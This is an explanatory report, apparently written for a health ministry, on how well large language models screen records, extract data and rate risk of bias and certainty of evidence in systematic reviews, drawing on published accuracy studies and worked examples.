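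The table shows several tests on medical reviews. The Gemini figures are from Kataoka and colleagues' own experiment, and the rest are from Huotala and colleagues' summary of earlier work.

| Model | Study year | Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 22,666 papers | 97% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | Six clinical reviews | 76% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | Two reviews | 90% and 96% | 71% and 12% |
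| GPT-4 | 2024 | The same two reviews | 81% and 88% | 99.6% and 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 2026 | Five sepsis reviews | 94% to 100% | 50% to 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 | 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews | 32% to 72% | Not given |

Much of the variation in results comes from how readily each tool includes records. GPT-3.5 found more relevant studies than GPT-4 in the two reviews that both screened, but in one of them it rejected only 12% of the irrelevant records, which saves hardly any work. Sensitivity is therefore not much use without specificity. A team can also adjust the threshold for inclusion. When Kataoka and colleagues lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash from 0.5 to 0.05, sensitivity rose from 88.9% to 97.5% and precision fell from 72% to 39%.

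The prompt probably matters for the same reason. Kataoka and colleagues told every model to include a record when in doubt. They think this helped, but they didn't run the test without that instruction.

Reviews with few relevant studies widen the spread further. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 100% on a review of blood pressure targets in sepsis, which had 17 relevant studies. A tool that misses 16% of relevant studies on average would still find all 17 about one time in 20. Across all five sepsis reviews, Gemini missed 4 of 259 relevant studies, which is better evidence. However, those reviews came from intensive care and had clear criteria, and the datasets were already public, so the model may have been trained on parts of them.

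The topic may matter most. On the software engineering reviews that Huotala and colleagues used, nine LLMs together missed between 18% and 85% of the relevant papers, depending on the review. Results varied more between reviews than between models. A tool's average performance on other reviews is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on the ministry's.

### Are newer models better?

Between May and September 2026, Kataoka and colleagues tested nine further models on 1,993 records from a review of depression in animals. None matched the 96.1% sensitivity of Gemini 3.0 Flash:

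| Model | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.1% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94.6% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.9% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91.1% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.9% | 72.2% |

The most recent Gemini models rejected more records despite the instruction to include when in doubt. Raising GPT-5.6's reasoning effort, which lets the model work for longer before it answers, had a similar effect, with sensitivity falling to 91.4% and precision rising to 64.3%. Kataoka and colleagues found that, at any given sensitivity, the newer models were no more precise than Gemini 3.0 Flash.

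This test used one dataset and one prompt. The review covered animal experiments, so it is only loosely a health topic, and 14% of its records were relevant, compared with 0.4% of the ministry's. Most of the models were also among the cheaper ones their makers offer. Other results from 2026 are mixed. Huotala and colleagues describe a study by Qiu and colleagues on health technology assessment, which judges whether a treatment is worth funding. In that study, LLMs reached 100% sensitivity with specificity of 86% to 93%. The GPT-5.1 test on Cochrane abstracts, from the same year, went as low as 32%.

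In an October 2026 study, Huotala and colleagues tested whether performance has stalled. The study concerns software engineering, so its findings should be applied to health reviews with caution. They ran eight newer LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of 1,726 papers from 24 reviews and compared the results with those of seven older models. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect screening and about 0 for guessing. Averaged over reviews, it rose from 0.347 for the older models to 0.365 for the newer ones, but averaged over papers, it fell from 0.433 to 0.412.

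The newer models again rejected more papers, and missed 59% of the relevant ones on average, compared with 49% for the older models. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 62% and GPT-4o missed 36%, but 75% of the papers Opus kept were relevant, compared with 51% for GPT-4o.

These losses are far worse than those in the medical tests, and the data may be part of the reason. In the two reviews where LLMs did worst on the full dataset, people had kept 86% and 72% of the papers, far higher shares than in a health search. Six of the eight newer models also ran at low reasoning effort. Still, both studies suggest that a team can't assume the latest model will miss fewer papers, and has to check the threshold again when it switches.

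### Full texts

Language models usually perform worse when screening full texts than when screening titles and abstracts. Kataoka and colleagues cite a study of six thoracic surgery meta-analyses in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a pooled sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%. In a 2026 study of 170 articles from one review, ChatGPT 5.0 also had a sensitivity of 87%, but its specificity was 70%. Review Copilot, a tool based on GPT-4, kept 97.6% of the relevant studies at full text, but its specificity was 47%, compared with 84% on titles and abstracts. Kataoka and colleagues haven't yet tested their own tool's full-text mode.

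If the ministry's LLM kept 38 trials at the first stage and 87% of those at the second, full-text stage, 33 would remain. Mistakes at the full-text stage are also harder to catch, because no later screening follows. The tool needs the full report of each trial. The extension can fetch open-access papers, but someone has to find the others through a library.

### Which decisions need a person

Most of the ministry's 9,960 irrelevant records need little judgement. A study in rats, an editorial or a trial of a cancer drug fails the criteria under any reading. A database field shows whether a paper was published in the right years more reliably than an LLM that sees only the abstract. A tool that gets one of these records wrong has simply made an error, and a better tool would make fewer. Hida and colleagues found that LLMs did consistently worse without an abstract, so for now a reviewer should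 look at any record that lacks one.

Other records are hard to judge because the protocol doesn't make clear whether they qualify, as with the trial that gave its health workers bicycles and phone credit. Another trial might enrol adults with diabetes, two thirds of whom also have high blood pressure. In a third trial, paid health workers might visit patients at home, but only with a nurse.

Crowd screening gives some idea of which eligible studies screeners tend to miss. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a regularly updated review, Cochrane Crowd volunteers found 109 of 123 eligible studies. The review team attributed the misses partly to training that included only five practice records, and partly to its decision to include trials of people without a clinical diagnosis, which were harder to recognise. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related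 Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, volunteers missed only 4 of 109 studies. One was a small modelling study from before the pandemic, and another had a title about SARS. Whether a study of an earlier outbreak counts as evidence on Covid-19 depends partly on what the people who asked for the review wanted to know.

Disagreement between LLMs can help to find such records. Huotala and colleagues found that the models disagreed much more on some criteria than on others, and a criterion they disagree on may well be unclear. A vote among the models would settle each record but would not clarify the criterion.

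The ministry's reviewers could instead note the borderline cases in the first few hundred records, describe each type in a sentence, and take the list to the officials who approved the question. If the officials decide that a mixed trial counts when more than half of its patients had high blood pressure, the reviewers would add this rule to the protocol, with the date and the reason. They would then screen all 10,000 records again, including those they had already rejected.

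If a team changes an inclusion criterion, screening the studies again could take each person up to another 83 hours. An LLM could do it for about $3 to $17 at the prices Kataoka and colleagues report, so the team has less reason to leave a bad criterion in place. But the low cost also makes it easy to keep adjusting a criterion until a favoured trial qualifies. Officials should therefore decide on any change before anyone tells them what the borderline trials found.

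## Extracting data from studies

Suppose screening went well and the ministry's reviewers have the full reports of all 40 trials. The pooled effect can be only as good as the data they extract. People extract data slowly, but an LLM can do it very quickly. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 27 seconds per study.

### How an LLM fills in the form

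Reviewers write the extraction form as a list of questions, such as "How many people did the trial assign to each group?", and specify the kind of answer each one needs, perhaps a number or an option from a menu. Software sends the questions and the trial report to an LLM, which returns an answer to each question. Kallmes, Thurnham and colleagues (2025), in *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*, describe how this works in AutoLit, a review platform that their company sells. The LLM can suggest answers for a person to accept or edit, or it can enter them directly. The platform highlights the passage behind each answer. Kallmes and colleagues call extraction based on users' own questions exploratory and say a person has to check it.

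In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) did much the same without a dedicated platform. They prompted the LLM to report only what the paper stated, without estimating, and to give a confidence level and the source section for every answer.

When an extraction tool shows where in a study report it found a number, reviewers can quickly check that the number appears there. This is less helpful for checking that it is the right number, because a better one may be in a table the tool didn't point to.

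### Looking up and choosing

Some fields have one correct answer that the study report states, such as the country or the number of people in the trial. Tools extract these fairly well. Kallmes and colleagues report that the part of AutoLit that reads abstracts was 91% accurate on study size, 78% on location and 74% on study type.

Other fields require a choice between results. One of the ministry's trials might report blood pressure at 6 months and at 12 months, from readings in the clinic and at home, for everyone it randomised and for only those who kept up their visits. That makes eight correct results, and the form has room for one. If the benefit fades, the 6-month result will look better than the 12-month one. The result for people who kept up their visits will probably look better than the result for everyone, since patients who drop out often do worse.

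When people extract data, choices about which data to select cause more disagreement than miscopying does. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* compared three reviews of hip replacement that included the same eight studies, using one review as the reference. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) summarise the results in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*. Depending on the outcome, the other two reviews differed from the reference in which data they selected 8% to 42% of the time, and had inaccurate numbers 8% to 17% of the time. Some of the differences in selection may not be errors, because the reference was another team's choice.

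The ministry's protocol can settle most questions about which result to extract with a rule, such as "use the 12-month clinic reading for all randomised participants". A reviewer can then look up the result and mark the LLM's answer right or wrong. Without a rule, the LLM will still return a number, but nobody will have decided which result the ministry cares about. Officials should help choose the time point, because a ministry that expects to pay salaries for years has little use for a benefit that disappears after six months.

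### Four kinds of error

An extractor can omit a value, enter the wrong one, assign it to the wrong trial group, or invent it. An example with three equally weighted trials can illustrate how each mistake affects a pooled result. If health workers changed blood pressure by −5, −5 and +1 mmHg in the three trials, the pooled effect is −3 mmHg.

| Mistake | Pooled effect (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| None | −3.0 |
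| Omission: the extractor leaves out the third trial's result | −5.0 |
| Wrong value: the extractor enters the third trial's standard error as its standard deviation | +0.9 |
| Wrong arm: the extractor swaps the groups in the first trial | +0.3 |
| Invented value: the extractor makes up −5 for a fourth trial that never reported blood pressure | −3.5 |

(The last row gives the fourth trial the same weight as the others.)

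Li and colleagues counted about 22,000 errors across all their tests. Omissions made up 87.8% of them and wrong values 10.3%. One wrong value gave the size of a control group as 32 when it was 17. The rest were wrong units and answers that were too vague, such as "randomized" where the paper described a computer-generated list.

An omission leaves an empty field, which a reviewer can at least see. But the field may also be empty because the trial never reported the result, so someone has to check the trial report.

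People also mix up trial arms. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* identifies a published meta-analysis whose reviewers had swapped the two groups' hospital admissions in one trial. The swap lowered the pooled risk ratio from 0.78 to 0.73, which exaggerated the benefit. It also lowered I², the share of the variation between trials that chance doesn't explain, from 46% to 0%, which hid the inconsistency between the trials' results.

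Invented values seem to be rare. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested Elicit and ChatGPT in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* and found seven invented values, or 4% of the extracted data.

### How one number reverses the result

The +0.9 in the table comes from the confusion between standard errors and standard deviations described in the first section. Say each trial has 100 people per arm and a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The standard error of each group's average is then 15 / √100 = 1.5. For the difference between the two groups,

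SE = √(15²/100 + 15²/100) ≈ 2.1, so weight = 1/SE² ≈ 0.22

If someone enters 1.5 as the standard deviation of the third trial, its SE drops to about 0.21 and its weight rises to about 22, a hundred times what it should be. The pooled effect becomes

(−5 − 5 + 100 × 1) / (1 + 1 + 100) = 90/102 ≈ +0.9

The mistake also makes the result look more certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from +0.5 to +1.3, compared with −5.4 to −0.6 for the correct data, and the ministry would read that health workers slightly but definitely raise blood pressure.

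Random-effects models can limit the damage, because they assume that the true effect varies between trials and usually weight trials more equally. Under a common version, the mistake moves the pooled effect only from −3 to about −2.7. But this doesn't help when trials measure an outcome on different scales, because reviewers then divide each trial's effect by its standard deviation to get a standardised mean difference. A standard deviation that is ten times too small makes that difference ten times too large.

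In *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, Sandercock (2024) found standard errors used as standard deviations in nine of the 16 effects in a highly cited meta-analysis of whether playing football improves adults' fitness. When he corrected them, the pooled effect fell from 1.43 standard deviations to 0.54. The figures were clearly labelled as standard errors in all nine trial reports. Only three of the mistakes produced effects large enough to look suspicious.

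The mistake is common, at least in sports science. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius, 2022) found it in 9 of 20 highly cited meta-analyses on strength training. The true share may be higher, because the review checked mainly the largest effects and couldn't check five of the meta-analyses.

The error is fairly easy to catch if someone looks. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) advises peer reviewers to look for standard deviations that differ markedly from those of the other studies, and to check the study with the largest weight against its report. Either check would catch the error here. The third trial would have 98% of the weight, and a standard deviation of 1.5 mmHg would mean that nearly all its patients had blood pressures within 3 mmHg of the average.

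Trial reports themselves are sometimes wrong. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* found published corrections for 24 of 127 articles that systematic reviews had included. One corrected a paper that had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. Even accurate extraction from the original paper would have carried this error into the review, so the ministry's team should look for corrections as well as trial reports.

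### How accurate people are

Mathes and colleagues found only six studies of human extraction errors and their causes, but the error rates in those studies are high. In one, reviewers missed or wrongly extracted about a quarter of items, and experienced reviewers did no better than beginners. In another, researchers rechecked two randomly chosen trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and found an error in the data from at least one trial in 63% of the meta-analyses. A third study found errors in half of the reviews from one Cochrane group.

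The effect on conclusions was usually smaller. In the Cochrane group's reviews, every data-handling error changed a pooled result, but none changed a conclusion. In the hip replacement comparison, the pooled risk ratios differed by at most 0.05. Agreement was worse for continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, and for rating scales. When different people extracted data from the same 45 trials, their effect estimates agreed to within 0.1 standard deviations for only 53% of the trials. In one of the ten meta-analyses of those trials, the pooled results differed by at least one standard deviation.

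One of the six studies compared having one reviewer extract data and another verify it with having two reviewers extract it separately. Verification produced about a fifth more errors, but separate extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. Most teams that use an LLM for extraction have it replace the first reviewer in the method that produced more errors, with a person verifying what it extracts.

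### LLMs on their own

Li and colleagues tested three LLMs on 58 randomised trials from six meta-analyses, two of them on high blood pressure. They ran the tests in April 2025, so the models are now well behind the newest ones. They gave each model a generic prompt first, then a topic-specific prompt that named the outcomes used in the meta-analysis. The table shows the results for statistical data, such as group sizes, means and standard deviations. Precision and recall are calculated as they are for screening, but with correct values in place of relevant records.

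| Model | Released | Generic: precision | Generic: recall | Tailored: precision | Tailored: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 86% | 21% | 81% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 91% | 45% | 95% | 76% |
| Grok-3 | April 2025 | 94% | 39% | 92% | 70% |

Most of the data the models extracted was correct, but they missed a great deal. Li and colleagues report that tailored prompts raised recall by up to 15%, but that figure is close to the average across all models and types of data. For Gemini's extraction of statistical results, the gain was 31 percentage points. Part of the improvement comes from telling the model what to look for, because the generic prompt asked for relevant outcomes without naming them. Asking a model to review its own answers raised recall by only about 2 points, and merging the answers of all three models raised it by about 6.

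If the ministry needs ten numbers from each of its 40 trials, an LLM that matches the best result in the table would get about 304 of the 400 right and 15 wrong, and would leave 81 blank. Filling in the blanks is tedious, but the wrong numbers are the bigger worry because nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones.

Li and colleagues sort extraction into three tiers by how much checking each kind of data needs, and set targets for recall and precision:

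| Tier | Data | Reviewer's job | Target (recall, precision) | Best recall with tailored prompts, and its precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study information, such as location and population | Check answers the LLM marks as low confidence | 80%, 90% | 84%, 89% |
| 2 | Study quality, including risk of bias | Interpret unclear or implicit reporting | 85%, 95% | 78%, 95% |
| 3 | Statistical results | Verify every value | 90%, 95% | 76%, 95% |

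On average across the 58 trials, none of the set-ups Li and colleagues tried met both targets in any tier. Tier 1 came close, and they call it achievable now because mistakes there rarely affect the pooled result. How much such mistakes matter depends on the review question, though. A trial's rural or urban setting is only descriptive in many reviews, but it determines whether the trial is eligible if a ministry restricts its question to rural districts.

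The three tiers are also based on the assumption that study information is easy to extract, but results from other tests conflict on this. The customised ChatGPT agreed with human reviewers on about 90% of items overall, and on 91% to 95% of study characteristics. But *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) reported 63% accuracy for study characteristics, the lowest of any type of data.

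Wang-Silvanto and colleagues used AI tools to repeat a human-only review of what pancreatic cancer costs patients and health systems, then checked the AI's extractions against the original. On average, 72.9% of extractions were accurate and 13.4% were incorrect, with most of the rest incomplete or missing. For cost data, 65.8% were accurate and 25.4% were incorrect. The AI did not extract all the data correctly from any study. It invented no data, which the researchers attribute to its working only from the PDFs they gave it.

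The test was published in August 2026, but the team had already presented results in 2025. The vendor has since replaced the feature they used, which was an earlier version of the one in AutoLit. The drug company Astellas paid for the study, which covered observational research on one disease. The human extraction table used to check the results probably contained mistakes too.

Even so, the result for costs matters to a ministry deciding what it can afford. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues suggest that costs are hard to extract because studies report them inconsistently, so the extractor has to interpret them. One study of health workers might give the cost per visit in 2015 prices, while another gives the cost per patient per year and includes training. A newer LLM may extract both correctly, but someone still has to decide whether to include training in the figure the ministry will compare.

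### An LLM with a person checking

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest real-world comparison so far of data extraction with and without AI. It covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items in six reviews that were already under way. For each study, one team had an LLM extract the data and a person verify it, while another team worked without AI. Assessors compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. The LLMs were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between November 2023 and June 2024.

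| | LLM with a person checking | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, which would be about 27 hours for the ministry's 40 trials. If the team extracted the same number of items per study, it would make roughly 150 major errors with the LLM and 160 without it. Missed items were the most common error under both methods.

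The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. The difference in all errors is larger, but its confidence intervals match a calculation that treats the 9,341 items as independent. Items extracted from the same study by the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. Gartlehner and colleagues say that classifying errors required subjective judgement and that teams found it hard to track their time consistently. The study supports the conclusion that an LLM with a checker did about as well as people alone, and faster, but it doesn't show how the LLM would do without the checker.

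Results from smaller studies vary more. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised crossover trial, people worked about 23% faster with an LLM, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that Elicit gave the same information as a human reviewer for only 21% of items. It gave more for 29%, and its answers for the other half matched only partly or deviated. The gap between this 21% and the customised ChatGPT's 90% agreement probably depends as much on how strictly each team defined a match as on the tools.

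*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for comparing a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (released in February 2026), with human-only extraction on 100 trials in children. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month to see whether the answers change, and test whether the model can find its own mistakes. They will check accuracy only where the two methods disagree, so they will miss any mistake common to both.

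### What to check by hand

A review team doesn't have to put the same effort into extracting every field. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, but only recommends this for the rest of the data extraction form. Mathes and colleagues likewise suggest concentrating effort on the data that a review's conclusions depend on.

The main blood pressure result needs only 240 numbers from 40 trials, because each trial contributes an average, a standard deviation and a number of people for each of two groups. The full form would have about 5,900 entries if it had as many per trial as in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. One person could extract the 240 numbers without looking at the LLM's answers, and a second could then compare the two sets. Helms Andersen and colleagues propose this arrangement for extraction in general. It provides two independent readings of the most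 important numbers and guards against automation bias. The LLM can fill in the other fields, with a person checking any that affect eligibility or cost.

Some disagreements between the person and the LLM will come from mistakes, which the second person can correct by checking the report. Others will arise because a trial reports two defensible results and the protocol doesn't specify which to use, for example when the trial measured blood pressure at 9 and 15 months but not at 12. The team then needs a new rule and, as with changes to the eligibility criteria, should agree on it before anyone sees which result favours the health workers.

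## Judging bias and the certainty of evidence

The pooled results of the ministry's 40 trials show that health workers lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg. To judge how much to trust this estimate, the reviewers rate each trial's result for risk of bias, then use GRADE to rate their certainty in the combined evidence. Both ratings depend on facts that anyone can look up and on opinions about how much a flaw matters.

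### RoB 2, question by question

The usual tool for assessing bias in randomised trials is RoB 2, which Cochrane's methodologists released in 2019 to replace RoB 1. Reviewers apply it to one result at a time, such as blood pressure at 12 months, because a trial can measure blood pressure well and strokes badly. As Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, the reviewer answers up to 22 signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A flow chart turns the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for each of five domains. The overall rating is generally the worst domain rating, though "some concerns" in several domains can add up to "high risk".

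| Domain | Fact to look up | Judgement to make |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | How did the trial assign people, and could staff foresee the next assignment? | Do differences between the groups at the start suggest that something went wrong? |
| Deviations from the intended interventions | Did patients and staff know who was in which group? | Did anyone change the care in a way that affected blood pressure? |
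| Missing data | How many people have no 12-month reading? | Did their blood pressure probably differ from everyone else's? |
| Measurement | Who took the readings, and did they know the patient's group? | Could knowing have influenced the reading? |
| Choice of reported result | Does the registered plan name this result? | Did the researchers pick it because it looked good? |

Two reviewers can agree on every fact in a trial report and still give opposite ratings for risk of bias. Suppose the report of one of the ministry's trials states that health workers took the final readings with an automatic cuff and knew which patients had received visits. One reviewer decides that this knowledge could not have influenced the readings, because the machine produces the number, and rates measurement as low risk. Another decides that it could have, because a worker can repeat a disappointing reading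 until a better one comes up. The second reviewer must then judge whether this was likely. Answering "probably no" gives a rating of some concerns, while "probably yes" gives high risk, which makes the whole result high risk too.

Before it rates deviations, the team also has to choose whether it wants to know the effect of offering people the programme or the effect of actually receiving the visits. A ministry pays for the offer, so it probably wants the first. The choice can greatly affect the ratings. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked at 20 trials from Cochrane reviews of the effect of adhering to treatment. Both the Cochrane authors and a separate panel rated all 20 as high risk, mainly because trials report adherence poorly. Among 20 other trials, from reviews of the effect of assignment,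 the Cochrane authors rated 4 as high risk and the panel rated 3.

### GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty

Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and reviewers can lower it by one or two levels for each of five reasons.

| Reason | Fact to look up | Judgement to make |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | How much weight do the high-risk trials carry? | Is that enough to distrust the pooled result? |
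| Inconsistency | How much do the trials' results differ? | Would the differences change the decision? |
| Indirectness | Where did the trials take place, and who ran the programme? | Would the effect be much smaller in the ministry's setting? |
| Imprecision | How wide is the confidence interval? | Does it include effects too small to be worthwhile? |
| Publication bias | Which registered trials never reported results? | Would their results have changed the answer? |

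Suppose the confidence interval around the 5 mmHg runs from 4 to 6, and the ministry has decided that an effect below 3 mmHg isn't worth paying for. The whole interval is above 3, so imprecision is no reason to lower the rating. Suppose also that the trials are reasonably consistent and mostly at low risk of bias, and that there is no sign of unpublished results. The remaining concern is indirectness, because all 40 trials took place in cities, where nurses supervised the health workers every week, while the ministry plans to send health workers to rural districts without nurses.

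The programme will lower blood pressure by 3 mmHg in the villages only if it keeps at least 60% of the 5 mmHg effect it had in the cities. One reviewer thinks it probably will, because health workers mainly measure blood pressure and remind people to take their pills, and neither task needs a nurse. This reviewer lowers certainty by one level, to moderate. The other reviewer notices that the nurses in the trials also arranged dose changes, which nobody would do in the villages. This reviewer thinks the effect could easily fall by half, and lowers certainty by two levels, to low.

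Neither reviewer has made a mistake. An LLM could read all 40 reports and list how often a nurse arranged a new prescription, and the list might change one reviewer's mind. But no trial tested the programme without nurses, so the reports can't show how well it would work without them. The 3 mmHg threshold, by contrast, reflects what the ministry thinks is worth the money. If officials would accept 1 mmHg, the programme could lose 80% of its effect and still be worthwhile, and the second reviewer might agree to rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

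The rating then changes the advice. GRADEpro's *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, a guide to the software many teams use for GRADE, defines moderate certainty to mean that the true effect is likely to be close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty, the true effect may be substantially different. With a moderate rating, the minister would read in the brief that health workers probably lower blood pressure in rural districts, and hiring them across the country while tracking the results would be reasonable. With a low rating, the minister would read that they may lower it, and a pilot in a few districts, or a budget for nurses, would look wiser. The panel also weighs costs, acceptability and other criteria, which the section on drafting the brief covers. If the two reviewers can't agree, the brief should give both ratings and explain that the reviewers differ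 over the nurses, since the ministry can do something about that.

### Agreement and chance

Most tests of AI on these tasks compare its ratings with people's, and the percentage that match can mislead. Suppose two raters each call 80% of trials low risk and the other 20% high risk. If they gave those ratings at random, they would both say low for 64% of trials (0.8 × 0.8) and both say high for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far they do better than that:

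kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree on 85% of trials, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. If both raters call 90% of trials low risk, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. This can happen in risk-of-bias judgements because reviewers often rate most trials the same way. It is best to look at both percent agreement and kappa.

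### Early tests of AI

RobotReviewer, a classifier from 2016, suggests ratings for several domains of RoB 1 and highlights the supporting text. In 2022, Arno, Thomas and colleagues published a randomised non-inferiority trial of it, designed to show that a new method is not worse by more than a set margin. For each study, one reviewer received a form that RobotReviewer had already filled in and the other received a blank form. Seven review teams finished, covering 145 studies. Reviewers with the pre-filled form were right 88.8% of the time and those with the blank form 90.2%, a difference within the margin. The trial couldn't establish whether RobotReviewer saved time. Reviewers could also overrule the software, so the trial doesn't show how RobotReviewer would perform alone.

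The first LLM results looked just as good. In 2024, Honghao Lai and colleagues tested LLMs on 30 trials, and Cruz and colleagues report that 84.5% to 89.5% of the domain judgements were correct. That test used a modified version of the older tool, which depends more on finding explicit statements in the text. Clark and colleagues reviewed studies published by January 2025 and found error rates of 10% to 56% for risk of bias, with a median of 27%. The true rates may be higher, because in many of the studies in their review, which also covered other tasks, the researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts to improve the score.

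RoB 2 has proved harder. In *Large language models for conducting systematic reviews*, Lieberum, Töws and colleagues (2024) describe their own attempt to apply it with Claude as a limited success, "far from replacing human reviewers".

### Newer tests on RoB 2

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) took one trial from each of 50 published meta-analyses. It compared the original review authors' ratings with those of OpenAI's o3 and of the study's own panel, whose members hadn't seen the original ratings. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 on 100 trials from meta-analyses in leading journals.

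| Who rated the trials | Study | Kappa on RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Review authors and the panel | Gandhi and colleagues | 0.36 |
| o3 and the panel | Gandhi and colleagues | 0.23 |
| o3 and the review authors | Gandhi and colleagues | 0.14 |
| Four LLMs and the review authors | Nyrhi and colleagues | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| The same LLM on two occasions | Nyrhi and colleagues | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| Members of the panel with one another | Gandhi and colleagues | 0.56 |

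(Gandhi and colleagues give partial credit for near misses and Nyrhi and colleagues don't, so the two studies aren't exactly comparable.)

Published agreement between people is often just as low. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues in which experienced reviewers reached a kappa of 0.16 for the overall rating and 0.04 for deviations from the intended interventions. These values make it hard to believe Huang, Tang and colleagues' description of RoB 2 as a procedure that "eliminates subjective guesswork".

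Nyrhi and colleagues point out that their LLMs' kappas are close to those of trained people, which they put at 0.15 to 0.20. This is weak evidence that the LLMs are as good as people, because when human ratings are this unreliable, both a perfect rater and a bad one would often disagree with them. A fairer test is to compare people and an LLM against the same panel on the same trials. In Gandhi and colleagues' study the people did better (0.36 against 0.23), but with 50 trials the confidence intervals overlap widely.

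Some other results are more favourable. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports overall agreement well above that of some human pairs but clearly below the roughly 80% that the best pairs reach. On randomisation, ChatGPT-4o agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rate 29 trials twice, and 73% and 76% of its domain judgements matched Cochrane's.

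However, Cochrane reviewers had rated 114 of those 145 domains as low risk. As in screening, a program that always gave the most common answer would have scored better than the LLM, matching Cochrane 79% of the time. But o3-mini did find 19 of the 31 flawed domains on its first attempt. The kappa for that attempt works out at about 0.32, which describes its performance much better than the 73% agreement does.

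### Which mistakes could a better model fix?

Lai, Lin and Liu sorted the 74 disagreements between o3-mini and Cochrane. In 19 of them, o3-mini and the Cochrane authors had taken different information from the trial report. In the other 55, o3-mini had found the same information but reached a different conclusion. Some conclusions drawn from the right information are simply wrong, so not all of these disagreements are matters of opinion. In Huang, Lai and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly extracted a sentence explaining that a psychologist had made the random list with a spreadsheet function. It then answered that the report gave no information about how the trial randomised people, a mistake that a better model should avoid.

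Other disagreements come from people following different rules. One trial's report didn't mention concealing the assignments. A Cochrane author accepted that they had been concealed because an experienced investigator and trial network had run the trial, while Huang, Lai and colleagues' panel judged only what the report contained. The two groups also disagreed about trials where patients rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had received the treatment, but the staff collecting the data didn't know. Claude can't match both groups, so the review team has to choose a rule for such cases and put it in the prompt.

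An LLM may also lack the necessary documents. To judge selective reporting, where researchers pick a flattering result, a reviewer has to compare the paper with the protocol they registered beforehand. All four LLMs tested by Nyrhi and colleagues failed to retrieve publicly available protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. A summary of *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* gives GPT-4o's accuracy as 87% when judging how trials generated their random sequence, which papers usually describe, but 42% for selective reporting, which usually can't be judged from the paper alone. This seems likely to improve as LLMs get better at using the web. For now, the ministry's team should download each protocol and give it to the model.

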